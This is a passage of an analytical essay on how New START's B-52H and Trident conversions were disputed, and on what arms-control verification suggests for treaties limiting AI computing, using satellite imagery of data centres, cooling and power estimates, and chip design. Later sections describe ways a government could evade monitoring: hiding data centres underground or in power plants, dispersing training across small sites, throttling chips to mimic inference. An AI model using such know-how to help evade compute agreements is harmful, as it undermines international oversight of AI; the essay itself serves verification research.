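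The pylons no longer raise a legal question, because New START expired in February 2026, as a witness told the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in April. Russia has no treaty right to inspect a B-1B, and the United States is no longer required by treaty to keep the sleeves in place or leave the connectors out.

The pylons would matter if the two countries negotiated a new limit on nuclear bombers. In 1991 the United States showed that the B-1 was not an ALCM carrier by closing its external joints and keeping its bays short. A B-1B with six pylons and a long bay would have neither feature. If the new pylons fit around the welded sleeves, inspectors could still confirm that the old ALCM pylons would not attach, but they would learn little about what the new ones could hold. Russia would have to look at the wiring in both the bays and the pylons, and the United States would have to decide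 how much of it to show. Few aircraft would be involved. The Air Force had 44 B-1Bs in 2025, and as of 2020 it planned to retire the last by 2036.

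## The B-52H and Trident conversions that Russia would not accept

The United States wanted to keep 46 B-52Hs nuclear and convert the rest, so it could not remove the whole type from New START's count, as it had done with the B-1B. It also wanted each Trident submarine to have 20 working missile tubes and four disabled ones. From February 2018, Russia said it could not confirm either conversion, and the two governments never settled the dispute.

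### What "incapable" had to mean

New START set three limits, which applied from 5 February 2018, seven years after the treaty entered into force. Each side could have up to 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and heavy bombers. A submarine tube without a missile was a non-deployed launcher, so it counted toward the 800 but not the 700. According to the official American commentary available from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from "breaking out" of the treaty by keeping spare launchers and then loading them with missiles.

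A country could take a weapon out of these totals by converting it or by eliminating it, which meant making it inoperable. To eliminate a bomber, for example, the country had to cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint. It then had to leave the pieces in view of satellites for 60 days.

Conversion required less than elimination. The owner had to make a launcher incapable of launching ballistic missiles, or a bomber incapable of using nuclear weapons, in a way the other side could confirm. The treaty did not require the change to be irreversible, and it set no minimum time or cost for undoing it. A weapon disabled in an accident could count as eliminated if repairing it would be impractically expensive, according to the American commentary, but conversions did not have to pass that test.

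START I had required changes to all of a bomber's weapons bays and to the joints that held missiles outside it. New START listed some methods for converting bombers and submarine tubes but also let the owner devise others, partly because the two presidents had told their negotiators to make verification simpler and cheaper. New START's procedure had four steps.

1. The owner notified the other side of the conversion and the method.
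2. If the method was new and the other side had questions, the two discussed it in the treaty's joint commission, where the owner might show diagrams and photographs or arrange a demonstration on site. The owner did not have to stop work in the meantime.
3. When the owner converted the first weapon of a type, it held an exhibition to show the features that distinguished the converted version.
4. The owner then made each converted bomber or submarine available for inspection for 30 days. A bomber could not fly during this period and had to stay at a viewing site.

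If the other side was still dissatisfied, it could keep complaining in the commission but could not block the conversion. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2016 that the other side had no right to object to a procedure or reject it. However, before the B-52H conversions began, Major General William Chambers of the Air Force told reporters that the method "has to be approved by both parties to the treaty", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Chambers may only have meant that the Air Force expected Russia to agree, but a Russian official could also reasonably have expected that the method would have Russia's agreement.

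In 2011, the Russian arms control expert Miasnikov pointed out in *Strategic Conventional Arms* that New START did not require irreversible conversions and let the converting side choose the procedure. He recalled that the United States had failed under START I to show that its changes to the B-1B were irreversible, and thought the same problem was likely to return when the United States converted nuclear bombers to conventional ones.

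### Converting part of the B-52H fleet

The United States announced how it would meet the limits in April 2014. It would disable four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, convert 30 B-52Hs and empty 50 ICBM silos, according to *U.S. Plans Balanced Cuts to Nuclear Launchers Under Treaty With Russia* (2014), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times. The plan reduced the total number of launchers and bombers from 886 to the limit of 800. Converting the tubes and bombers accounted for the whole reduction (14 × 4 + 30 = 86), because the empty silos still counted as non-deployed launchers. The United States valued keeping its options open, and an American official called the plan "a bit of a hedge".

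The first B-52H, serial number 61-1021, completed its conversion at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in the summer of 2015. Air Force Global Strike Command said in *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion* that the Air Force would convert 30 operational aircraft and 12 in storage in Arizona by early 2017. The stored aircraft also counted toward New START's limits, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force was converting them to avoid destroying them. The Air Force eventually converted 41 aircraft, one fewer than planned.

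The United States changed only the electrical equipment that a B-52H needs to use nuclear weapons. TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* quotes a 2018 Russian letter listing what the United States had told Russia it would do. Technicians would remove the "nuclear code enabling switch and interconnection box" and fit a plate to prevent anyone from using such a switch. They would also remove some cable connectors and cap the wire bundles that had led to them. The Air Force left the bomb bays and pylons usable because the aircraft still needed them for conventional weapons.

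This conversion was more closely tied to nuclear capability than the B-52G's strakelets were, since a crew without the switch presumably could not prepare a nuclear weapon for use. But it was less thorough than the B-1B conversion, because the capped wires stayed in the aircraft. The plate and the missing connectors were visible to an inspector but not to a satellite.

The Air Force therefore planned a separate external marker so that people could tell which bombers it had modified. Before the work began, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, then head of Global Strike Command, said the marker was "basically going to be a box" that would be "outboard visible", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

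The feature that observers now use seems to be on the nuclear-capable aircraft instead. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that these B-52Hs have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage. The antennas match the "elephant ear" antennas that, according to AirVectors, the Air Force added in the 1980s to mark cruise-missile carriers for SALT II. If both accounts are right, the United States reused an old marker, and a B-52H without the antennas is now supposed to be conventional. Wilson's box may have been an earlier design or an additional marker.

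Either marker helps analysts count the two groups and inspectors find the aircraft they want to examine. Neither affects what a B-52H can do, so Russia had to rely on inspections to check whether the marker was accurate.

The inspections did go further than before in one respect. *Bomber Inspections “More Intrusive” under New START*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, explaining in 2010 that inspectors could use radiation detectors on objects in a bomber's bays. The detectors could confirm that a bomber was not carrying a nuclear weapon that day, but not whether it was able to use one. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers.

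### Four disabled tubes on every submarine

After the conversion, each of the 14 Trident submarines could carry 20 missiles instead of 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the fleet counted as 280 launchers instead of 336. At most 240 of the 280 counted as deployed, because two submarines were usually in overhaul.

Under New START, the Navy could disable a launch tube by making it too short or too narrow for the smallest submarine missile the United States deployed, by removing equipment essential for a launch, or by devising its own method. The Navy apparently removed the gas generators, which push a missile out of its tube before the missile's engine fires, and bolted the tube covers shut. A tube without a gas generator cannot launch a Trident, but it is still large enough to hold one.

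If the Navy had only removed the missiles from these 56 tubes, all 56 would have counted toward the treaty's limit of 800 as non-deployed launchers. Because it had also removed the gas generators, the Navy considered the tubes converted and counted none of them. Russia could reasonably ask whether the Navy had converted the tubes or only emptied them and put some of their parts in storage.

Satellites could not help with this question, because a submarine with 20 working tubes has 24 hatches, just like one with 24 working tubes. The disabled tubes were also harder to monitor than those on the cruise-missile submarines, which carried no ballistic missiles. A Trident submarine regularly takes on missiles, so seeing a missile loaded would not prove a violation. Under the treaty, Russian inspectors could return to a submarine base to check that converted tubes still could not launch missiles.

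The Navy could have satisfied Russia more easily by welding a steel structure inside each tube to narrow it. An inspector can measure a tube, and the structure would be difficult to remove. But this would have cost more and reduced the value of the hedge.

### Russia's objection and the American reply

On 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect, Russia said publicly that it could not confirm that the United States had made some Trident launchers and B-52Hs incapable of using nuclear weapons. A statement on 27 February put the numbers at 56 launchers and 41 bombers, according to *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. The Foreign Ministry said that the United States had removed these weapons from the count "unilaterally", cited the clause that requires the other side to be able to confirm a conversion, and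 asked for a solution acceptable to both countries.

The figure of 41 bombers is consistent with the American account. Scappatura and Tanter (2026) report in *After New START*, a paper for the Nautilus Institute, that 30 of the converted aircraft are in the active fleet, ten are in storage, and the Air Force lost the other in an accident.

Russia also had a smaller complaint, about four silos that the United States used for training. They had counted as training launchers under START I, but the United States now called them "training silos", a category that does not appear in New START. The United States argued that the treaty covered only full-scale launchers and that these replicas could not fire a missile. This seems the better reading, though the United States could have avoided some suspicion by showing Russia why it had changed the label.

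Russia's statements became sharper during 2018. In the spring Vladimir Ermakov, who directed arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said that Russia would discuss extending the treaty only after the United States fully returned to compliance. TASS (2018) reported that in October the ministry called the situation unacceptable and said the American total exceeded the limit of 800 by 101. Russia then sent American lawmakers an unsigned letter, which the Wall Street Journal published in January 2019. In the letter, Russia said it had been unable to corroborate the Trident conversions since 2015, according to *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019), an article on Military.com.

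Russian inspectors had seen a converted B-52H by the end of 2015, but Russia still objected to the conversions for two reasons. The first was that inspectors cannot tell what a bomber's electrical equipment can do by looking at it. They can see that a connector is missing, but cannot test whether the aircraft has another path for the signal. The second was that the United States could put the missing parts back.

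The United States answered that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible. While the treaty was in force, Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes and bombers still could not use nuclear weapons. On this view, the inspections made up for the ease of reversal.

The text of the treaty strongly supported the American reply. In its commentary, published in 2010, long before the dispute, the United States had already distinguished inoperable weapons from incapable ones and said that the owner could go ahead with a conversion while the other side asked questions. Removing launch equipment was also a listed method for submarine tubes. Russia had signed a treaty with these rules, and a Russian expert had understood in 2011 what they allowed.

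But Russia was right that the conversions weakened the limit of 800, which was meant to restrict spare launchers. A tube that the Navy can refill after replacing a few parts is very close to a spare launcher. The reply also barely addressed Russia's first objection, because the right to inspect an aircraft again is of limited use if inspectors still cannot tell what its equipment does.

In 2017 the two governments reportedly considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but they never issued one. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the maximum it allowed, without settling the matter. Russia evidently considered keeping the treaty more important than resolving its complaint. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control specialists, later argued that fully implementing the treaty again would let Russia pursue its concerns about the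 conversions.

### What the disputed weapons were worth

In February 2018 the United States reported 652 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,350 warheads, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia reported 527, 1,444 and 779. Because the American total was at the limit of 800, counting even one disputed tube or bomber would have put it over.

| | American total, February 2018 | With every disputed item counted | Limit |
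|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 652 | 693 at most | 700 |
| Warheads | 1,350 | 1,391 at most | 1,550 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 901 | 800 |

The last row adds 56 tubes, 41 bombers and four training silos to the American figure. The first two rows add only the bombers, because an empty tube was not deployed and carried no warheads. Those rows count all 41 bombers as deployed with one warhead each, which overstates the total, since some were in storage and one no longer existed. Even so, the United States would have stayed within both limits, so the dispute affected only the limit that also covers non-deployed launchers and bombers.

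If the United States had put the disputed items back into use, refilling 56 tubes and restoring 30 bombers, its deployed missiles and bombers would have risen from 652 to 738, which is 38 above the limit. The *Defense Primer* gives about 1,000 warheads for 240 submarine missiles, or roughly four each. At that rate, the tubes would have added about 230 warheads and the bombers 30, counted as one each, bringing the total to around 1,610.

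This advantage was real, but the United States had a larger, undisputed one in its 400 Minuteman III missiles. Each carried one warhead, though the Air Force had originally deployed the type with three. Returning them all to three could in principle add 800 warheads without using any converted tube or bomber. TWZ notes, however, that some missiles would need new equipment and that there might not be enough warheads.

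Another 30 nuclear bombers would not have given the Air Force more missiles to launch. A B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the 46 that stayed nuclear had room for 920, but Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate that only about 500 were assigned to the fleet. The extra bombers would have let the Air Force spread these missiles over more aircraft and bases.

### The end of inspections and of the treaty

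The American reply depended on inspections. Both sides suspended these in March 2020, two years after the dispute began, because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and never resumed them. From then on, Russia had no way to check inside a B-52H or a Trident tube, though this was partly its own choice after it suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

Satellites could still count bombers, submarines and silos, and the Deep Cuts Commission thought each side could monitor these totals with fairly high confidence, but counting hatches did not show which launch tubes worked. The United States also had doubts about Russia. According to Schneider (2026), whose paper *The INF Treaty and New START* is strongly critical of Russia's record, the State Department said in 2026 that Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's limits more than once in recent years.

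In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea, but told the New York Times in January, "If it expires, it expires." The offer did not include inspections, so it would not have helped Russia with the converted weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an Axios report from that day saying that negotiators had discussed continuing to observe the limits, though neither president had approved an agreement. Schneider wrote in June that the United States still appeared to be observing the limits.

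### Restoring the bombers and the tubes

In December 2024, before New START expired, President Joe Biden signed a defence law that allows the Air Force to make the converted B-52Hs nuclear-capable again once the treaty is no longer in force. According to Scappatura and Tanter, the administration can choose whether to do this. If it does, it must begin the process within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029.

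*Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reported the Air Force's estimate for the work. For 30 aircraft, that is $150,000 each, less than half what the Air Force once expected to pay to put strakelets on each B-52H, even before adjusting for inflation. Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 programme office, called the work "relatively easy". Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an Air Force-oriented research group, thought the necessary wiring was probably still in place, which fits the Russian letter's description of capped wires.

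Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, disagreed, saying restoration would cost "a great deal of money" on top of the expense of keeping old B-52s in service. The Air Force estimate may well leave out some costs, such as training crews and certifying the aircraft for nuclear missions, but even ten times the estimate would be only $1.5 million per bomber.

It is less clear how long the restoration would take. The law sets a deadline of 2029, but the technical work may go much faster. The original conversion is a rough guide. The Air Force started it in the summer of 2015 and had finished all 41 aircraft by March 2017. Restoring 30 should not take longer if the parts are available, though the Air Force would have to schedule the work around the new radars and engines it is also fitting to its B-52s.

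In June 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then the head of Global Strike Command, said the Air Force was "ready and prepared" to add nuclear capacity to its bombers and land-based missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025). After the treaty expired, the command told TWZ that it could make the entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable if the president ordered it, but TWZ reported that the government had not announced any plan to do so. Restoring all 30 converted B-52Hs would have raised the number of nuclear-capable ones from 46 to 76. The present figure is probably slightly lower, because a B-52 has since been lost in a fatal crash, according to Novelly's *Air Force will resume B-52 radar testing with second bomber* (2026).

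Congress also set aside $62 million in the July 2025 budget law to convert Ohio-class submarine tubes to accept additional missiles, but barred the Pentagon from committing it before March 2026, the month after New START was due to expire. If the money covers all 56 tubes, that is about $1.1 million each, seven times the estimate for a bomber but very little compared with the cost of a new submarine.

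Missiles may be harder to obtain than working tubes. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe (2026) told a House subcommittee in April, in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, that building more of the current Trident missiles "is not practical", because some parts are obsolete and the industry that made them has shrunk. The Navy will not start deploying their successor until 2039. Missiles for the 56 tubes would have to come from its existing stock, which must also supply the first eight submarines of the new Columbia class from fiscal year 2030. Those submarines have only 16 tubes each, so the disputed tubes will disappear as the Ohio class retires.

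These estimates support Russia's claim that the United States could easily reverse the conversions, especially on the bombers. They do not show that the United States broke the treaty, because a B-52H without its switch could not use nuclear weapons until someone replaced the switch. But because the conversions were cheap to reverse, they depended heavily on continued inspections. Eliminating a bomber by cutting off its wing would have lasted after the inspectors left, because reattaching the wing would be expensive.

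## What satellites can tell about an AI data centre

Russia objected to the B-52H and Trident conversions because the United States could cheaply reverse them and satellites could not see them. Data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, seem better suited to a treaty checked by satellite. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars, need as much electricity as a city and stand in the open.

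Governments might want to count AI chips because rivals will hesitate to limit their own AI work if they can't check each other's. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that fear of AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, or of losing control of AI systems, could bring even hostile states to an agreement. Their paper focuses on work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, which includes training the most advanced models.

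Proposals to limit AI computing set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists one by Anthony Aguirre that would prohibit more than 10²⁰ operations per second, and one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues that would prohibit more than 10¹⁹. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit arithmetic often used for training, so these limits equal about 50,000 and 5,000 H100s. A third proposal, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Satellites could help a great deal with the 50,000-chip limit but hardly at all with the 16-chip threshold.

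### What the pictures show

The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to maintain a public database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with large fans stand beside the building or on its roof, because the chips produce a lot of heat. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

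An analyst can recognise most of these features at a resolution of 50 centimetres, but needs about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a cooling unit. In 1979, Milburn and Watman credited only the best American satellites with that resolution, but anyone can now buy such images.

Satellites are especially useful for following construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. FAS checked an image taken less than three weeks earlier and found the foundations unfinished. The steel was only nearing completion in August.

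It is harder to tell when a finished building starts work. To judge this at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on coloured streaks that spinning fan blades leave in satellite images, and on water vapour above the cooling towers. Infrared satellites could help by measuring heat directly. The British company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that such images often reveal a site starting up days or weeks before any public announcement, but this is marketing aimed at investors. Thick cloud also blocks infrared as well as visible light.

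### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of how many chips a building can run. One example is Epoch AI's calculation for a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska.

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling and count the units. One building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across.
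2. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these figures into a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building lists a water flow that works out at about 212 MW.
3. Some of this capacity removes heat from lighting and power supplies, so the computing equipment must use less than 210.5 MW. Epoch AI normally assumes that a Google site needs at most 1.2 times as much power in total as its computing equipment does. The equipment in this building would therefore use between about 175 and 210 MW, a figure known as IT power.
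4. Analysts divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. If they do not know which chips are inside, they infer the type from estimates of what the owner has bought.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power and a mix of four types of Google chip. Together, these chips could do the work of about 199,000 H100s ("H100-equivalents").

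Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that means a range of about 170 to 330 MW. If the assumed mixture of chips is right, this corresponds to about 142,000 to 279,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, but the mixture is a guess, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The method's record is good, but Epoch AI adjusted the cooling model using some of the same data it uses to measure the errors. The method can also fail badly when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 MW, which was impossible for a building that size. A government trying to deceive analysts who rely on satellite images could encourage such mistakes.

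The largest sites are now far bigger than Omaha. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts New Carlisle, which Amazon operates for Anthropic, first in November with about 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee (946 MW) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW). The Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. The gap between the first two is much smaller than the likely error, so their order could be wrong. The order also depends on the measure, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

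### What the outside does not show

Two sites with the same cooling equipment can hold very different amounts of computing power. The Huawei site has about 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 480 per megawatt. Google's site in Omaha has about 840 per megawatt. The difference comes mainly from the chips, which satellite images cannot show. Epoch AI can estimate computing power because companies sell chips on a fairly open market and investors demand figures. A government that made its own chips for a secret programme would leave fewer clues.

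Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, researchers on AI computing, argued in 2024 that, for this reason, satellite images were of limited use. FAS replied that images still give independent evidence of construction and a broad estimate of capacity. Both can be right, because verifying a treaty limit on the size of buildings would take much less information than verifying a limit on chips. Baker and colleagues, including Heim, treat satellite images only as a supplement to monitoring devices, whistleblowers and other methods.

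The exterior also does not show whether the chips are being used for training, which creates or changes a model, or inference, which runs a finished one. Companies use the same sites for both. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as a place where the owner may experiment on, train or deploy models, and notes that its buildings may or may not be networked together. A site could switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model without changing its external cooling equipment.

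A data centre's owner is not always its user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 in Memphis and its competitor Anthropic as the user. Many such rental agreements are secret. If a treaty limited how much computing each company or country could use, analysts would need contracts as well as satellite photographs.

Satellite images reveal even less about Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside. Each can still house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

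### Small, hidden and scattered sites

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable detection at about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that, the cooling equipment starts to resemble what other buildings use.

| Site | Typical cooling | What it could pass for |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Little else, since a building this small rarely has such equipment |
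| 1,000 H100-equivalents, 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a pad | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100-equivalents, 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre shipping container |

The limit of 10 MW comes from a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test does not show that analysts could search a whole country without many false alarms. FAS doubts that they could find even very large data centres without a tip about the location. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi knowing only the county, and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's.

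Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a government could hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment would look normal. They also consider infrared detection promising because heat is difficult to mask. These claims are compatible if the site is large, since a river that carries away hundreds of megawatts of heat will become warmer. The warming from a 10 MW site might be too slight to notice.

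Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be hard to hide. They also suggest an upper limit of about a million hidden chips, because researchers can probably trace the rest of the 20 million chips in the world to an owner. This limit is weaker than it looks because knowing that a company bought a chip does not reveal where the company put it, and a government could hide chips that belong to a well-known firm.

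Chips could also be hidden in a declared data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers secret rooms and areas that supposedly contain no chips, and recommends cameras and inspections to find them. Satellites would be little help. If the Omaha site had 10 percent more cooling than it needed, Google could add chips equivalent to about 20,000 H100s without changing anything outside, and the increase would be well within Epoch AI's margin of error.

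The owner might not need one large site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. If these were H100s, each site would draw about 5 MW, half the draw of the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. Exchanging data over long distances makes training harder and slower, but a government evading a treaty might accept that. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory and to treat the search for secret data centres as a secondary check.

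### Exterior features a treaty could require

Wasil and colleagues expect that an agreement might restrict the form, size, number and location of large data centres. They also suggest that governments could promise not to interfere with satellite monitoring, as the START treaties required. They do not specify what a permitted building should look like, and they did not propose the four designs below, which extend the arms-control idea to data centres.

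| Required feature | What it shows | Tied to capability? | Who can see it? | Cost to fake or undo | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substation below an agreed size, with limits on other power sources | The most power the site can use | Yes | Satellites, if the equipment is outdoors | High for a large increase, lower for a small one | Weak points in the power supply |
| Cooling plant below an agreed size | The most heat the site can remove | Yes | Satellites with very sharp images | High, unless the owner can hide the extra cooling | Little beyond the site's capacity |
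| Separate buildings for training and inference | What the owner says each building is for | No | Satellites see the buildings, but not their use | Very low | How a company divides its computing |
| An open layout, with no roof over power and cooling equipment | That analysts can see the equipment they need to count | Only through the other features | Satellites | Moderate, but a new roof is obvious | The position of equipment that an enemy might attack |

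A limit on substations would be easy to explain, but it would also need to cover generators, because gas turbines let an owner quickly exceed a limit on grid power. Analysts can count the turbines. At Colossus 1, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. FAS counted 12 in a satellite image from that October, and reports that xAI had removed the extra ones after complaints.

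The capacity of a substation is harder to estimate from a satellite image. In Memphis, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation, so FAS inferred that another of similar size had about the same capacity, and its estimate was close. Where no utility publishes such figures, the treaty would have to require the owner to declare the equipment's rating and perhaps to let inspectors read the plates on the transformers.

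Cooling is better evidence in one respect, because it has to remove the heat wherever the power comes from. But a cooling unit can remove up to twice as much heat as Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. It also removes more heat in cold weather, so a limit designed for summer would leave spare capacity in winter. A treaty could reduce the first problem by listing approved cooling units and a maximum number of fans, much as START I listed the length of the B-1's bay doors.

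Putting training and inference in separate buildings would label each building's use without restricting it, like the antennas that reportedly marked B-52Hs equipped for cruise missiles. The owner could change a building's use by loading different software, or connect two buildings with a buried cable. The separation might still help inspectors by giving them fewer places to check, and the owner could reinforce it by limiting the network inside the buildings.

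Separating AI from ordinary computing would be more meaningful. At the Huawei site, two of the three zones have enough cooling for AI chips and the third does not. An ordinary data hall with weak cooling could not run a dense AI cluster, so its exterior would nearly be a functionally related observable difference. The hall could still run fewer AI chips spread through the building.

A rule requiring open layouts would extend SALT II's ban on shelters over missile silos to substations and cooling equipment. This would be a burden in some countries, since Chinese substations are often inside buildings and those in the Emirates may be indoors because of the heat. Owners might accept the rule more easily for new sites than for existing ones. The most valuable part could be a ban on covering a building during construction, because FAS thinks the foundations can reveal how many rows of computer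 racks the owner plans to install.

### Whether power is a lasting measure of capability

Size and power are arguably functionally related features. A data centre needs electricity and cooling to run its chips, whereas a B-52G could probably still have launched cruise missiles without strakelets. A 10 MW site cannot, on its own, do as much computing in a given time as a 1,000 MW site with similar chips. The owner also can't easily remove the evidence, because the site needs its fans and transformers to work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* similarly argues that the cooling for billions of dollars' worth of equipment is hard to hide.

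However, each megawatt supports more computing every year. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site's IT power to grow by two-thirds by 2028, from 237 to 395 MW, and its computing capacity to grow 4.5-fold, to 904,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since 2024, while the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months. These rates imply that computing per megawatt at the largest sites doubles about every two years.

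Negotiators could apply a version of the type rule by counting every megawatt as 1,000 H100-equivalents, whatever chips were inside. The Huawei site would then count as 170,000, about twice its estimated capacity, while Omaha in 2028 would count as 395,000, less than half of its estimated capacity. China would be unlikely to accept a rule that overcounted its chips and undercounted America's, and the error would grow unless the two sides kept revising the figure.

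Better training methods make the problem worse, because they reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If this requirement halved every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, and computing per megawatt doubled every two years, the power needed for the same capability would fall by a factor of eight every two years. Work that requires a 1,000 MW site today would fit into a 10 MW site in about four and a half years, and satellites might no longer find it.

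A treaty could lower its limit each year to keep up, but it would then have to cover many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity as a 0.1 MW data centre.

A fixed limit on power would still restrain anyone trying to build the most capable model of the day, since a larger site can do more with the same chips and methods. It would be much less useful for keeping an existing capability out of reach. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking each new chip from the factory would remain more effective, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the method does not depend on the size of the building that houses them.

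## AI chips and clusters built to be distinguishable

A data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a model or running one, so an agreement that restricted training but allowed inference would need a difference inside the building, either in the chips or in the cables between them. There is usually no such difference today, just as some cruise missiles had the same casing whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional.

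### Why the same chip can do both jobs

A chip running a language model takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and combines them with the model's stored numbers, called weights, to calculate the next token. Training begins with the same calculation. The chip then compares the result with the correct answer, works backward through the model to find how each weight should change, and adjusts the weights using these corrections, called gradients. Scher and Thiergart point out that both jobs consist of the same basic arithmetic, and an owner can switch a chip from one to the other by starting a different program.

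Training leaves some traces. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, thousands of chips started and stopped together, and the data centre's power use jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. Training also tends to keep chips busier than inference does. But Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could afford to disguise both signs. For example, if training normally used 40 percent of a chip's capacity and inference used 20 percent, a government could slow its training to use 20 percent. The work would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which might be acceptable to a state already spending billions on a secret programme.

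Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computing. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar problem with synthetic data, which one model generates for another to learn from. If generating the data took up most of the computing used in training, hardware that hindered only the weight updates would leave most of the work unaffected.

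No author appears to have applied SALT II's term, functionally related observable differences, to AI hardware. The closest idea is in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which considers a treaty requiring every cutting-edge AI chip in a country to have certain design features, including a unique identifier. The country would report where its chips were, and the other parties would verify that few chips at those sites lacked the features and that few chips were in use anywhere else. The features would be closer to START I's distinguishing features than to SALT II's observable differences, because someone would have to enter the sites to check them.

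### Chips that can only run models

A chip that could run models but not train them would be like a bomber without a bomb bay. Companies including Groq, Amazon (Inferentia) and Etched (Sohu) have designed chips mainly for inference. Some of these chips run operations in a fixed order that suits inference, and lack the operations used in training to work backward through a model.

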